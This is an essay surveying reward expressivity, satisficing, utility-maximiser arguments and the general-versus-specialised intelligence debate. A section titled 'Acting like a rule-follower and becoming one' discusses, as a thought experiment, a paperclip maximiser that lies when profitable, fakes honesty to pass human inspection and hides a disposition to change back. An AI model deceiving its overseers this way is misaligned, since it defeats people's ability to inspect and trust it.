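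In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues asked which tasks Markov rewards can express. One kind of task they considered is a set of acceptable policies, which a reward expresses if it makes every acceptable policy optimal and every other policy worse. They found a task with only two states and two actions that no Markov reward can express.

Suppose that an agent gives presents to two children, Ann and Ben, in turn, and each time chooses between a train and a doll. The state is whose turn it is. The rule is that the children must get different presents, and it doesn't matter who gets which. Let A(train) be the total discounted reward on Ann's turns if she always gets trains, and define A(doll), B(train) and B(doll) in the same way. The four policies have these values:

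- train for Ann, doll for Ben: A(train) + B(doll)
- doll for Ann, train for Ben: A(doll) + B(train)
- trains for both: A(train) + B(train)
- dolls for both: A(doll) + B(doll)

The two acceptable policies contain the same four numbers as the two unacceptable ones, so each pair has the same total. If both acceptable policies have the highest possible value, V, both totals are 2V. Neither unacceptable policy can exceed V, so each must equal V. Any reward that makes both ways of choosing different presents optimal therefore also makes it optimal to choose the same present for both children. A reward also can't make both acceptable policies better than both unacceptable ones, because the acceptable policies' total would then have to be larger.

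Abel and colleagues state that this task is inexpressible whatever the discount, and however the actions move the agent between the two states. They give "always move in the same direction", on a grid where the state is the agent's position, as another example. They also sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could not express some of the sets, and they tended to express fewer when the policies in a set were less alike. Even when a suitable reward exists in each of several environments, no single reward may work in all of them. This is a problem for copying a person's rule, because the person applies the same rule in every environment.

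An obvious solution is to give the agent a memory. If the state includes the last present, a reward of 1 for choosing a different one is enough to express the rule. Abel and colleagues accept that reward could depend on history, but point out that the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length, so that thirty choices between two presents produce about a billion histories.

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can represent. They start from the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, here applied to gambles over histories:

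- Completeness: the agent prefers one of any two gambles or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing the same third option into two gambles doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

An agent whose preferences satisfy all four ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function. Rewards that depend on history then follow trivially, since the reward for a step can be the change in utility that it brings. Markov rewards need a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utility, it requires that

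u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

where t is a single step, A and B are two ways things could continue, and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1. An earlier step can therefore weaken or remove a preference about what happens next, but it can never reverse it. The rule about presents needs a reversal, because a doll is better for Ben after Ann gets a train, and a train is better after she gets a doll.

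Promises have the same structure. Which of two buyers a person should sell a house to may depend entirely on which one they promised it to. The rule "never lie" needs no such reversal, provided the state includes what the agent believes. The function with values of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on effectively gives a Markov reward for each honest decision, discounted by half at every step. A maximiser without memory could therefore copy a person who never lies but not one who keeps promises.

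### Good enough

Satisficers are a problem even for utility functions over the whole history. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective. One objective it discusses is to make something happen with at least a certain probability, such as 50%, with no preference for a higher one.

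Suppose an agent can randomise, with any odds, between an action that brings about the desired outcome and one that does not. If the outcome has utility a, the alternative has utility b, and the agent picks the first action with probability p, its expected utility is b + p × (a − b). When a is greater than b, a higher probability is always better. When a equals b, all probabilities are equally good. No choice of a and b makes every probability from 50% upwards equally good and every lower one worse.

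The claim in Armstrong's draft holds only in a weak form. If a satisficer settles on a 60% chance, a function that counts both actions as correct makes that choice optimal, but it also makes a 10% chance optimal, which the satisficer would reject.

Subramani and colleagues show that the objective becomes expressible if the threshold applies after the averaging, so that a policy scores 1 when its expected reward reaches 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The resulting agent still maximises a score, but it is no longer an expected utility maximiser. An agent that satisfices on several Markov rewards can also follow rules that an agent maximising a single one cannot. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of deterministic policies, some combination of Markov rewards can pick out that set. In the presents example, we could keep one score for trains and another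 for dolls, weighted so that each child counts equally, and require at least one child's worth of each. Only the two acceptable policies would meet both requirements.

Strict priorities are difficult for a different reason. Someone might always prefer the option with the lower risk of telling a lie, and consider a friend's welfare only to break ties. If risks come in steps of one in a million and welfare ranges from 0 to 1, a utility function that subtracts more than a million for each lie reproduces this person's choices. If the differences in risk can be arbitrarily small, no finite penalty is large enough. Subramani and colleagues note that some priority orderings of this kind can't be represented by any function that assigns a single real number to each policy.

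*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) lists satisficing, strict priorities and constrained goals (maximising one quantity within limits on others) as more expressive than Markov reward. More expressive objectives may be harder to optimise. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive objectives they compare are intractable to optimise in general, and conclude that none is both dominant in what it can express and straightforward to optimise with current methods.

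### Acting like a rule-follower and becoming one

So far we have been free to choose the maximiser's utility function to suit the agent it is copying, but a maximiser may already have its own goal. A standard example is an AI that cares only about how many paperclips exist. It will tell the truth while this persuades people to supply it with wire, and lie as soon as a lie would bring more paperclips. It therefore doesn't fully emulate the behaviour of a rule-follower that never lies, even if it never has occasion to lie.

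A maximiser could turn itself into a rule-follower. In the 2013 debate with David Pearce, Eliezer Yudkowsky explained that a paperclip maximiser would choose changes to its own program as it chooses any other action, by the expected number of paperclips. Another participant concluded that it would make itself less rational if that led to more paperclips. This might happen if humans could destroy a machine they didn't trust and could tell when it was only pretending.

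Suppose people will supply wire for 1,000 paperclips, but only to a machine whose program they have inspected and found incapable of lying. Without their help the maximiser can make 100. If it rewrites itself to be unable to lie, it will miss out on 50 paperclips that it could have gained by lying, but it will still end up with 950, so it does. Later, when a lie would bring 50 more paperclips, the rewritten agent tells the truth without working out the consequences. It now matches the rule-follower's process as well as its behaviour. Telling the truth on that occasion doesn't maximise paperclips, although the decision to become honest did.

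If the inspection were easy to fool, the maximiser would pretend, because pretending would be worth the full 1,000. The same participant suggested that the maximiser might also hide a disposition to change back when convenient. A maximiser therefore has a reason to become a rule-follower only when acting like one is not enough. It also has to know how to write the new program and what the program will do. A critic in the debate objected that such an agent has no reliable way to know in advance which changes to itself will serve its goal.

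### Exploitation

Maximisers might still be the general case in practice if every capable agent had to behave like one. A well-known argument for this has two premises. The first is that an agent whose preferences violate any of the four axioms is exploitable, so somebody could offer it a series of trades that leads to a certain loss, like the swaps that began and ended with an apple. The second is that capable agents will not be exploitable. The conclusion is that capable agents will act as if they maximise expected utility. Bales rejects both premises.

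An agent can violate continuity without exposing itself to a certain loss. A person who puts honesty strictly first might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of telling a lie, and would also pay a penny to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk or any smaller one. This may be a bad bargain, but it isn't a certain loss, and Bales finds no argument in the literature that violating continuity leads to one. Elliott Thornley has argued that no exploitability argument for completeness works for advanced AI, but Bales suspects that one does if the aim is only to model how such systems behave, rather than to show how they decide.

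Bales argues against the second premise that immunity to exploitation may not be worth the effort. Exploitable preferences do harm only if someone knows about them, wants to take advantage of them and is able to. Such a person could usually use lies or threats instead, which consistent preferences don't protect against. Calculating expected utilities over a detailed description of the world is also computationally intractable, and the effort of making preferences consistent could be better spent on something else, such as understanding financial markets better.

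Bales also points out that company boards vote by majority, which can give a board cyclic preferences. A majority may prefer X to Y (Alice and Bob), Y to Z (Bob and Carol), and Z to X (Carol and Alice). Companies do well in fierce competition despite this. Bales offers the example only as suggestive, and it is fairly weak evidence about single agents, since boards have reasons for voting that are unrelated to efficient decisions.

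Bales accepts a weaker conclusion, that pressure to be competent will push AI systems towards approximating expected utility maximisers, especially in situations that they often meet and where exploitation is a real danger. A highly capable agent could still follow strict rules or settle for a good enough outcome. Modelling such an agent as a maximiser is informative only if one specifies what its utility function can depend on, and Bales argues that this requires substantive knowledge of the agent, such as how its developers trained it. The resulting model can be wrong. For instance, a model that allows only Markov rewards will mispredict an agent that keeps its promises.

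## The case that intelligence is always specialised

A maximiser can copy a promise-keeper only if its utility function can depend on past promises, and Solomonoff's predictor works only because its prior gives more weight to short programs. Both general systems therefore start with something that suits them to some problems more than others. Some researchers conclude that no intelligence is really general, and that the systems we call general are specialists in the things we happen to care about. Their arguments draw on a theorem about learning, the resources needed to build a generalist, and the way evolution shaped the human mind.

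### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose a learner sees the right yes-or-no answers for two items, A and B, and must predict the answer for a third, C. There are eight possible sets of right answers: YYY, YYN, YNY, YNN, NYY, NYN, NNY and NNN. If the learner sees yes for A and no for B, only YNY and YNN are left, and C is yes in one and no in the other. Any other pair of answers for A and B also leaves one set in which C is yes and one in which it is no.

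A learner that always predicts that C has the same answer as B is right for YYY, YNN, NYY and NNN, and wrong for the other four. Those four are the ones a learner gets right if it always predicts the opposite of B's answer. Any other rule also scores one half on average across the eight possibilities.

This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorem. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves a general version by the same kind of counting. If there are n possible inputs and k possible answers, and the learner has seen the answers for m inputs, then k^(n−m) functions fit what it has seen. For any unseen input, each answer is right under k^(n−m−1) of those functions, or one in k. Studying the data more carefully can't help, because all the remaining functions would have produced the same data.

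Their example is a function f that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in that range. The observations are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit them, and f(0) takes each of its 19 possible values in about 15 quintillion of these. Most people would guess that f(0) = 0, but f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), in arithmetic that starts again from 0 after 18, also fits the observations and gives f(0) = 9.

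Ebtekar and colleagues show that experience alone can't teach a learner which functions to expect. A series of learning problems is itself one large problem, in which each "answer" is a whole function, so the same counting argument applies to it. They also imagine natural selection acting on a population of creatures, each born with a fixed function, in which a wrong answer to the day's question is fatal. If every function is equally common at the start, the creatures that survive the first three days have only a 1 in 19 chance of surviving a new question on the fourth, which is no better than if they guessed at random.

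David Wolpert published the best-known version of the no free lunch theorem in 1996. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, distinguish it from a second result with the same name. Wolpert's version states that every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all yes/no problems. The second states that for every learner there is some problem on which it will probably do badly and another learner would do perfectly. The second result is closer to the claim that every learner is a specialist, although the problem may be one that nobody will ever face.

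*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that every notion of general learning depends on a distribution of tasks. Anyone who calls a learner general must have some range of tasks in mind, even if they don't specify it.

The theorem is about learning from examples, so it limits an observer who has only a specialist's outputs, but not a universal Turing machine that already has the specialist's program. Someone who has memorised a telephone directory is a specialist of a sort. Hearing them recite a thousand numbers would not help an observer predict the next one, so the observer would need the directory to match them.

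### Are humans general?

Yann LeCun bases his position partly on this theorem. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, an interview with James Manyika of Google, he says a completely general intelligence can never exist, because any system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. He thinks human intelligence is very specialised, and points out that a $30 gadget can beat most of us at chess. He objects to the word "general", but has no doubt that machines will eventually be as intelligent as humans in all domains.

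LeCun also co-wrote the fullest statement of this view, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), in which Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues consider two reasons for calling humans general. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can do many different things, such as plan, walk, reason and recognise objects. They reply that the same adult can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. The second is that people can learn to specialise in anything. They reply that even the best human specialists can be poor by any outside standard. Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player in history, seems good at chess because we compare him with other people, but it is no longer difficult to write a program that beats him easily.

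Those who argue that intelligence is always specialised use evolution to explain why we mistake our own for general. We find walking and seeing easy because our ancestors needed to do them well, and we find chess hard because they didn't need it, although chess is easier for a computer than walking or seeing. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox. Because we rarely notice the tasks that our minds can't handle, our intelligence seems general to us.

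This explains how people could wrongly believe themselves to be general, but it doesn't show how much they are missing. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation as something animals do and humans can't do well. But people discovered echolocation in bats and built sonar, so we could both detect this gap and fill it with a machine. There may be other gaps that nobody can detect, but it is hard to say how large or important they are.

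LeCun put the same view more bluntly on a podcast in December 2025, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly on X. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accused him of "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the kind of data it learns from. But he argued that the design of a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that the human brain and today's large AI models both come close to this. LeCun had also said that people lack the memory to search through enough chess moves. Hassabis answered that it was remarkable that humans had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

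Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Hassabis that humans have neither universal nor general intelligence. They use Legg and Hutter's idea of universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in all computable environments, and define general intelligence as the ability to adapt to any computable task given time and resources. They argue that even if the brain is roughly equivalent to a Turing machine, which they think is far from obvious, its memory, time and attention are limited, and it can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions.

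The last point is true, but it doesn't show that humans are narrower than anything else. There are about 10^315,653 ways to assign a yes or no to every combination of answers to 20 yes/no questions, and nearly all of them have no description much shorter than a complete table of about a million entries. No computer could learn a significant fraction of them either.

The point about limited time matters more. A person with pencil and paper can follow the rules of a chess program and reproduce its moves. Suppose the program examines a million positions a second and the person examines one a minute. One second of the program's work would take the person almost two years of working without sleep. This person can play chess as well as the program in Hassabis's sense but can't play it well at all in LeCun's, although Hassabis and LeCun agree about what would happen in a match.

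### The cost of generality

Goldfeder and colleagues present a second argument as a restatement of the no-free-lunch theorem. A system with finite energy will do better by spending it on a finite set of tasks than by spreading it over infinitely many, where each task's share would approach zero.

The argument about energy is separate from the theorem, which does not involve energy and holds even for learners with unlimited computing power. The argument assumes that each task needs its own share of energy, but a child who learns one method of multiplication can use it on any pair of numbers without further learning. Whether a generalist has to divide its resources among its tasks therefore depends on how much those tasks have in common.

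Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. When they don't, a neural network may suffer from "negative transfer", because the tasks compete for the same parameters or because training on one changes the parameters in a way that worsens performance on another. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, succeeded with training and a design aimed at that one problem. Goldfeder and colleagues expect that an AI that had to fold both proteins and laundry would be worse at proteins than a specialist, unless it effectively contained a specialist. Some large models already do something similar by sending each input to only a subset of their parameters.

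That exception matters for emulation because a system with a protein specialist inside it can do whatever the specialist does, and from outside it would count as one system that folds both. The remaining argument is that a fixed budget produces more skill at a task if all of it goes to that task. This is very plausible, but a generalist with a large budget can still beat a specialist with a small one.

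They also reject Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as infeasible, because no finite system could do well in every computable environment. But the definition provides a scale, which can be useful even if no system reaches the top. It also gives simple environments much more weight than complex ones, so the theorem, which weights all problems equally, doesn't apply to it.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose that researchers aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead of general intelligence. A system with it could learn to surpass humans at anything humans can do, and could learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly the system learns new skills. Many people would call such a system general, so the disagreement with Hassabis here is largely about words.

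In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014), Stuart Armstrong noted that AI researchers had aimed at general intelligence since 1956 but had succeeded only in narrow areas such as chess and Jeopardy!, and he took this as some evidence that generality is hard. That evidence is now much weaker. Goldblum and colleagues describe how a single type of neural network, the transformer, has since replaced the separate methods once used for tasks in vision, language and other areas.

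His toy model of social, spatial and scientific abilities does not depend on that history. In it, a (100, 5, 5) mind has a power of 2,500, the product of its three scores, while a (10, 10, 10) mind that takes the same effort to build has a power of only 1,000. Multiplying the scores favours balanced minds, since one very low score greatly reduces the product. The specialist still wins because Armstrong assumes that a high score in a single ability takes little effort to achieve. If the same effort could build a (14, 14, 14) mind instead of a (10, 10, 10) one, the balanced mind would win with a power of 2,744. We would need to know how much effort these scores really take to say which mind is the better choice.

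An obvious way to build a generalist is to combine specialists. If a (100, 5, 5) mind and a (5, 100, 5) mind combined perfectly, the result would be (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000. Armstrong supposes that they combine badly and produce only (21, 21, 5), with a power of 2,205, which is less than that of either specialist alone, even though building it presumably took as much effort as building both.

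Commenters on the post pointed out that good mathematical methods exist for combining predictors, giving more weight to those that have been right more often. But these methods require the predictors to predict the same thing. Someone planning an expedition like Columbus's has to decide how much time to spend charming royalty, inspecting ships and testing the crew, and each decision affects the others. An expert on ships and an expert on courtiers could each give good advice without knowing how to divide the time.

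The computer engineer Wei Dai raised the strongest objection. Humans specialise in hundreds or thousands of fields, such as chemical engineering and programming, and they did so before evolution had produced any specialised intelligence for those fields. If building a general intelligence and letting it specialise is not one of the best ways to get a specialist, this success needs some other explanation. (Kaj Sotala's suggestion that the general part might be only a module for acquiring skills would fit the same facts.)

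Armstrong replied that humans are still poor general intelligences by any standard not based on humans. For example, they would be hopeless at predicting what a complicated, randomly chosen Turing machine would do. But as someone pointed out in another comment, nothing else with limited computing power could predict it either. Armstrong's better reply was that "a minimum of understanding and planning" may achieve a lot, especially when each generation can build on earlier discoveries. This would explain how a species with only modest general ability could produce chemical engineers. But Armstrong thereby concedes that even modest general ability is very valuable, which is most of what Wei Dai needed.

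### Modules or a library

Psychologists had a similar dispute in the 1990s. The cognitive scientist Jerry Fodor had argued that vision and language depend on modules, separate mechanisms that each handle one kind of task, but that reasoning does not. *Modularity in cognition* recounts how several researchers, including the anthropologist Donald Symons and the founders of evolutionary psychology, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, then proposed that reasoning and decision-making are modular too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* contrasts the resulting picture of the mind as a Swiss Army knife, which has a tool for each job, with the all-purpose problem solver of early AI.

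Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, argue that specialised mechanisms work better than general ones. A mechanism that does two different jobs must compromise between them, which is why the body has a heart to pump blood and a liver to break down poisons instead of one organ for both. Vervet monkeys have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, because the right response to a leopard is to climb a tree, to an eagle to look up or dive into a bush, and to a snake to stand up and search the grass. With a single general alarm, they wouldn't know which to do. Citing Symons, Cosmides and Tooby add that natural selection could shape our minds only for situations our ancestors met, so although an ability to solve unfamiliar problems might be useful now, its usefulness can't explain how it evolved.

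Their second argument is stronger. They claim that a mind with only general mechanisms could not have kept our ancestors alive, and they give three reasons.

The first argument is that no single test of success works in every area of life. For example, a learner that discovers it should avoid sex with relatives must not conclude that it should also avoid helping them.

The second reason is that some of the necessary facts cannot be observed within one lifetime. According to the biologist W. D. Hamilton's theory of kin selection, a gene for helping relatives spreads when C < r × B, where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the relative, and r is how closely they are related. For a full brother r is 1/2, so if helping lowers a woman's reproductive success by 1 unit, she should help only if her brother gains more than 2. She cannot learn this from anything she observes. The people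 around her will also teach her the wrong rule, because selection has given them different interests. By the same reasoning, her brother should want her help whenever he would gain more than 1/2, and their mother should want her to give it whenever he would gain more than 1. Natural selection can find the right threshold because it acts on the results of many different designs over thousands of generations.

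Their third reason is that a mechanism with no knowledge of its task has to consider every option, and in most real problems the number of options grows too fast for that. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun describes how AI researchers discovered this. In the 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver, a program meant to solve any problem that could be stated as a search. One such problem is finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. There are 181,440 possible routes through 10 cities and about 60 million billion through 20.

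Samuels (1998), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, replies that these arguments don't address another possible kind of mind. In his Library Model of Cognition, we are born with specialised knowledge about objects, numbers, other people and so on, but we reason with it using general mechanisms. Vision and language might still have their own modules. Cosmides and Tooby argue that two different problems usually need two different "solutions", and Samuels points out that a solution could be either a mechanism or a body of knowledge. If it can be a body of knowledge, their argument supports a library as much as modules. If it has to be a mechanism, they need to show that specialised mechanisms would outperform a general mechanism with a good library, and he finds no argument for that.

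The vervet calls illustrate the difference. The monkeys need three responses to three predators, but a single mechanism could look up the right response in a list with three entries. A library could also contain the rule about helping relatives, or advice about which options to ignore. Samuels agrees that a general mechanism with no specialised knowledge would usually lose to a specialist. Cosmides and Tooby accept that some mechanisms may be general if they work alongside specialised ones, and they count a mechanism as specialised if it merely operates on specialised representations. The two positions are therefore quite close, and Samuels notes that it is difficult to design an experiment to distinguish them. Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, argue that the field should give up the debate, which has preoccupied psychologists and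 philosophers for almost 40 years.

Samuels's reply removes one reason for thinking that a general mechanism can't do the work of a specialised one, but the library still needs a source. Natural selection could have supplied it in humans, while an artificial optimiser would have to get it from its designers or from data.

A more radical version of the specialist view denies that intelligence is a single thing that different minds have more or less of. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, call this pluralism, and contrast it with the realist view that intelligence is a single capacity. One of their examples is the desert ant, which finds its way home by keeping track of the distance and direction of each stage of its journey. This works well in a featureless desert but would fail in a forest, where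 landmarks are more useful. A realist can say that ants and humans solve the same problem, planning a route under uncertainty, in different ways, but a pluralist answers that only an outside observer sees these as the same problem.

Even if the pluralist is right, it makes little difference to whether a general system could emulate the ant. If an ant has walked 3 metres east and then 4 metres north, anyone who can do the geometry can work out that its nest is 5 metres away, roughly to the south-west. They don't have to share the ant's problem or be more intelligent than the ant on some common scale.

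### Real problems are not a random sample

The main technical reply to the no-free-lunch argument is that the theorem gives every possible problem equal weight, when in the real world some problems are more common than others. In the example of A, B and C, suppose that YYY and NNN each come up a quarter of the time, and the other six share the remaining half equally. The learner that gives C the same answer as B is now right two thirds of the time, while the one that gives the opposite answer is right one third of the time.

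Goldblum and colleagues argue that real problems are uneven in a similar way, because they tend to have low Kolmogorov complexity, while almost nothing in a uniform sample does. The chance that a random string of bits has a description even 100 bits shorter than itself is less than 1 in 10^29. Yet when they trained neural networks on standard image and tabular datasets, they used the networks to compress the correct labels to well below their original size, even after counting the size of the network.

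They then tried to show that neural networks share the preference for simplicity. In one experiment they took tables of data from unrelated fields, including records of airline delays and clicks on advertisements, and turned each row into an image with one pixel per column. They trained a small network of a type designed for photographs on these images. Neighbouring pixels had nothing to do with each other, so the network's built-in assumptions about images were wrong, but it still did well on new examples. A mathematical bound based only on the simplicity of its solutions accounted for most of its performance.

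In another experiment they measured how likely GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was to produce number sequences generated by short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability fell exponentially as the formulas got longer, roughly as it would under Solomonoff's prior, and larger versions of the model favoured simple sequences more strongly. Networks with random parameters, which had seen no data, also favoured simple sequences, so training is not the only source of the bias.

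People often cite the theorem as a reason to choose a suitable method for each problem by hand. Goldblum and colleagues reply that a computer could make the choice. If it tested 100 million models on 20,000 examples and picked one, there would be a more than 99% chance that the model's accuracy on those examples was within 3.4 percentage points of its accuracy on new data. They also combined a small image network, which works best with little data, with a large one, which works best with a lot, and gave the combination a preference for the small one. The combination did well with both little data and a lot.

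Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in decisions about how to build real systems. They are right to reject the theorems' equal weighting of problems, but it doesn't follow that one learner can be good at everything that matters. They themselves say that transformers do a bounded amount of computation for each input, and so can't carry out some simple procedures that need many repeated steps.

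The preference for simplicity also needs a justification. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that this preference is a substantive assumption about which models are good, and that the assumption includes a choice of language for measuring simplicity. In the example with numbers from 0 to 18, there are 361 functions of the form ax + b and just as many of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. Both families contain a function that fits the three observations. The second family looks contrived to us, but it would be almost as easy to describe as the first in a language with a single symbol for x³ − 4x².

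Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute that real data have simple structure, but ask what that structure is simple relative to, and why. If the answer is that simplicity has worked so far, that is an argument from past problems to future ones, and they have shown that the theorem applies to those too.

Their own answer is to measure simplicity relative to the information the learner already has. The complete text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with an internet connection can retrieve it with a short command. They therefore give Solomonoff's predictor access to all available background information, such as a snapshot of the web. They prove that, up to a constant, a rival can then do better only to the extent that its program contains information about the data that the background doesn't.

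This result improves on Solomonoff's original bound, which was useless against a one-megabyte specialist because the predictor could lose up to 8 million bits more than the specialist did. If the specialist's program is available online and a 100-character address is enough to find it, the extra loss is at most about 800 bits plus the constant. An ideal generalist therefore predicts much worse than a specialist only when the specialist has information that the generalist cannot look up. The predictor is still uncomputable, and the result covers prediction but not action. It also guarantees only that no realistic alternative will be much better, not that the predictor will be accurate.

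### What survives on each side

The no-free-lunch theorem shows that a learner with no bias can't learn, and Hassabis, Goldblum and Ebtekar all accept some version of this. But one bias may suit many fields, so the theorem doesn't show that each field needs its own learner. In the opposing argument, Turing equivalence shows only that a system could match a specialist with unlimited time and memory, as with the person who takes two years to work through one second of a chess computer's calculations.

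The argument from limited resources holds up better than the one from the theorem, but its strength depends on how much specialists have in common. Suppose a generalist has to include 1,000 specialists, each described in 1,000 bits. If they have nothing in common, it needs a million bits. If 900 of the bits are the same in every description, it needs only 900 + 1,000 × 100 = 100,900 bits, about a tenth as many. The experiment with airline delays and a network designed for photographs suggests that quite different tasks can have a lot in common, while negative transfer shows that some tasks interfere with each other. We can't infer from either result how much is shared across the whole range of things that people do. Even when 900 bits are shared, the generalist is about 100 times the size of any one specialist. If every bit uses up limited resources, someone who needs only one task done should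 therefore still build the specialist.

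## The case that generality is the ability to build specialists

Even if a specialist is the most efficient way to do one task, something has to build it. This suggests a position between the two extremes, in which a system can be general without being good at everything, provided it can make, choose and combine specialists. On this view, generality lies in the process that produces skills, so someone who holds it can accept nearly everything LeCun says about the limits of any single skill.

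### A module for acquiring skills

In the comments on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, Kaj Sotala described a "skill acquisition module" that could generate specialised modules for particular domains but would not itself be intelligent. People can learn very different skills with enough practice and instruction, though Sotala thought we are probably limited to domains that map easily onto the kinds of thinking we are born with. He suspected that an ordinary person who could think natively in a few more domains, and translate new concepts into them, might easily come across as superintelligent.

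One way to test for such a module is to let a system practise an unfamiliar task and measure how much it improves. EBR-bench does this with a board game. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs are Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Fable 5.2.

Another commenter on the 2014 post imagined an intelligence specialised in building other specialised intelligences. It might be very good at making optimisers for any goal but terrible at deciding which goals to give them. Building a specialist and knowing which one to build are therefore separate abilities, and a general system needs both.

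### One algorithm or many

The online essay *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* defines general intelligence as efficient optimisation across domains. The definition includes efficiency because random search eventually solves any problem with a finite number of options. The essay calls general intelligence compact if a single algorithm, not composed of narrower ones, could achieve it for real-world problems. Under the rival "ensemble" hypothesis, a general optimiser combines many narrow ones, which it selects or generates to suit the problem.

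The hypotheses differ most on transfer. If general intelligence is compact, an agent that gets better at predicting one kind of thing should get better at predicting many others. If it is an ensemble, the agent has to learn each domain, and according to the essay, progress towards very high intelligence is likely to be much slower and less worth paying for.

A commenter replied that an agent could have one of three designs. A "simple" agent applies a single process to every task without adapting internally. A "universally adaptable" agent needs special-purpose processes but can generate them as tasks arise. An "ensemble specialized" agent has a stock of such processes and can do little that they don't cover. The essay's author mostly meant the universally adaptable design, which is also what Sotala described.

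The commenter argued that improvements can transfer in this design too, because anything that makes the agent better at generating special-purpose processes helps in every domain. The author answered that such an agent would learn new domains faster but would be no more accurate in the ones it already knew. That seems right, but it only weakly supports the simple design. As the commenter observed, even a simple agent that becomes good at chess has to learn about particular arrangements of pieces, which won't help it at Go.

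The essay also suggests that the more exploitable structure the world has, the more likely one compact algorithm can exploit all of it. The commenter's counterexample is a flat plain with a hundred very tall, sharp spikes. An optimiser that knows where the spikes are can do extremely well, but it has to find and handle each one separately.

The essay's main evidence comes from human brains. Adults with damage to one region of the visual cortex may lose the ability to tell faces apart but still distinguish objects, and in very rare cases the reverse happens. Six-month-old babies can distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. The author concludes that we have no general algorithm even for faces, and that we become good at chess or the piano by developing dedicated circuits.

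This is good evidence that adult skills are specialised, but much weaker evidence about how they arose. A general learner that saw only human faces should also get better at recognising them. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* argues that nearly all mental algorithms come from one learning mechanism, and that evolution supplied only this mechanism, a reward system, a rough architecture and a few simple circuits.

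In a 2000 experiment, researchers rewired ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. This auditory cortex developed the feature detectors typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though not quite as well as usual. Some blind people have learned to echolocate, and they process the echoes mainly in cortex that other people use for vision.

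Anatomists find the same areas in the same places in nearly every human brain. Innate areas would explain this, but a uniform cortex could also produce the pattern by learning, because the nerves from the eyes and ears arrive in the same places too. The dispute is about how much of our specialisation evolved and how much is learned. Both essays describe an adult brain full of specialised circuits and a learning process that can make more of them.

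### Search that works for many goals

The process that makes specialists might be partly a search procedure. The AI researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) defines general-purpose search in *What's General-Purpose Search* as a process that takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves it. Because the goal can change without changing the process, the process can also work on parts of its own problem. For example, a route-finder looking for a way from Los Angeles to Seattle can run itself again to find a way from Los Angeles to Sacramento.

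Large problems have too many possible plans for a search to generate them all and throw out the bad ones, which is how many people imagine search working. A plan with 30 yes-or-no decisions has about a billion versions. If the decisions fall into six independent groups of five, a search that handles the groups separately has to consider only 6 × 32 = 192 options. In Wentworth's example of a trip to the grocery store, someone with a busy week first looks for a free hour and then picks a store near wherever they will be, because free time is harder to find than a store.

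Efficient search also needs heuristics for deciding where to look first, and these tend to be specialised. Wentworth answers that general methods exist for generating them. The best understood is problem relaxation, in which one ignores some of the constraints, solves the easier problem, and uses its solution as a guide to the original.

If the walls of a maze are ignored, the shortest path to the exit is a straight line. Suppose that one partial route has covered 3 metres and stops 4 metres from the exit in a straight line, and another has covered 2 metres and stops 6 metres away. The first route must be at least 7 metres long and the second at least 8. The search extends the first, and if that route reaches the exit after a total of 7.5 metres, the search can drop the second without exploring it further.

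Wentworth adds that heuristics usually depend on the environment but not on the goal. Looking for a free hour first is a good rule for a busy person, whether they are planning a meeting, a workout or a trip to the cinema. A system that has learned such rules for an environment can reuse them when its goal changes.

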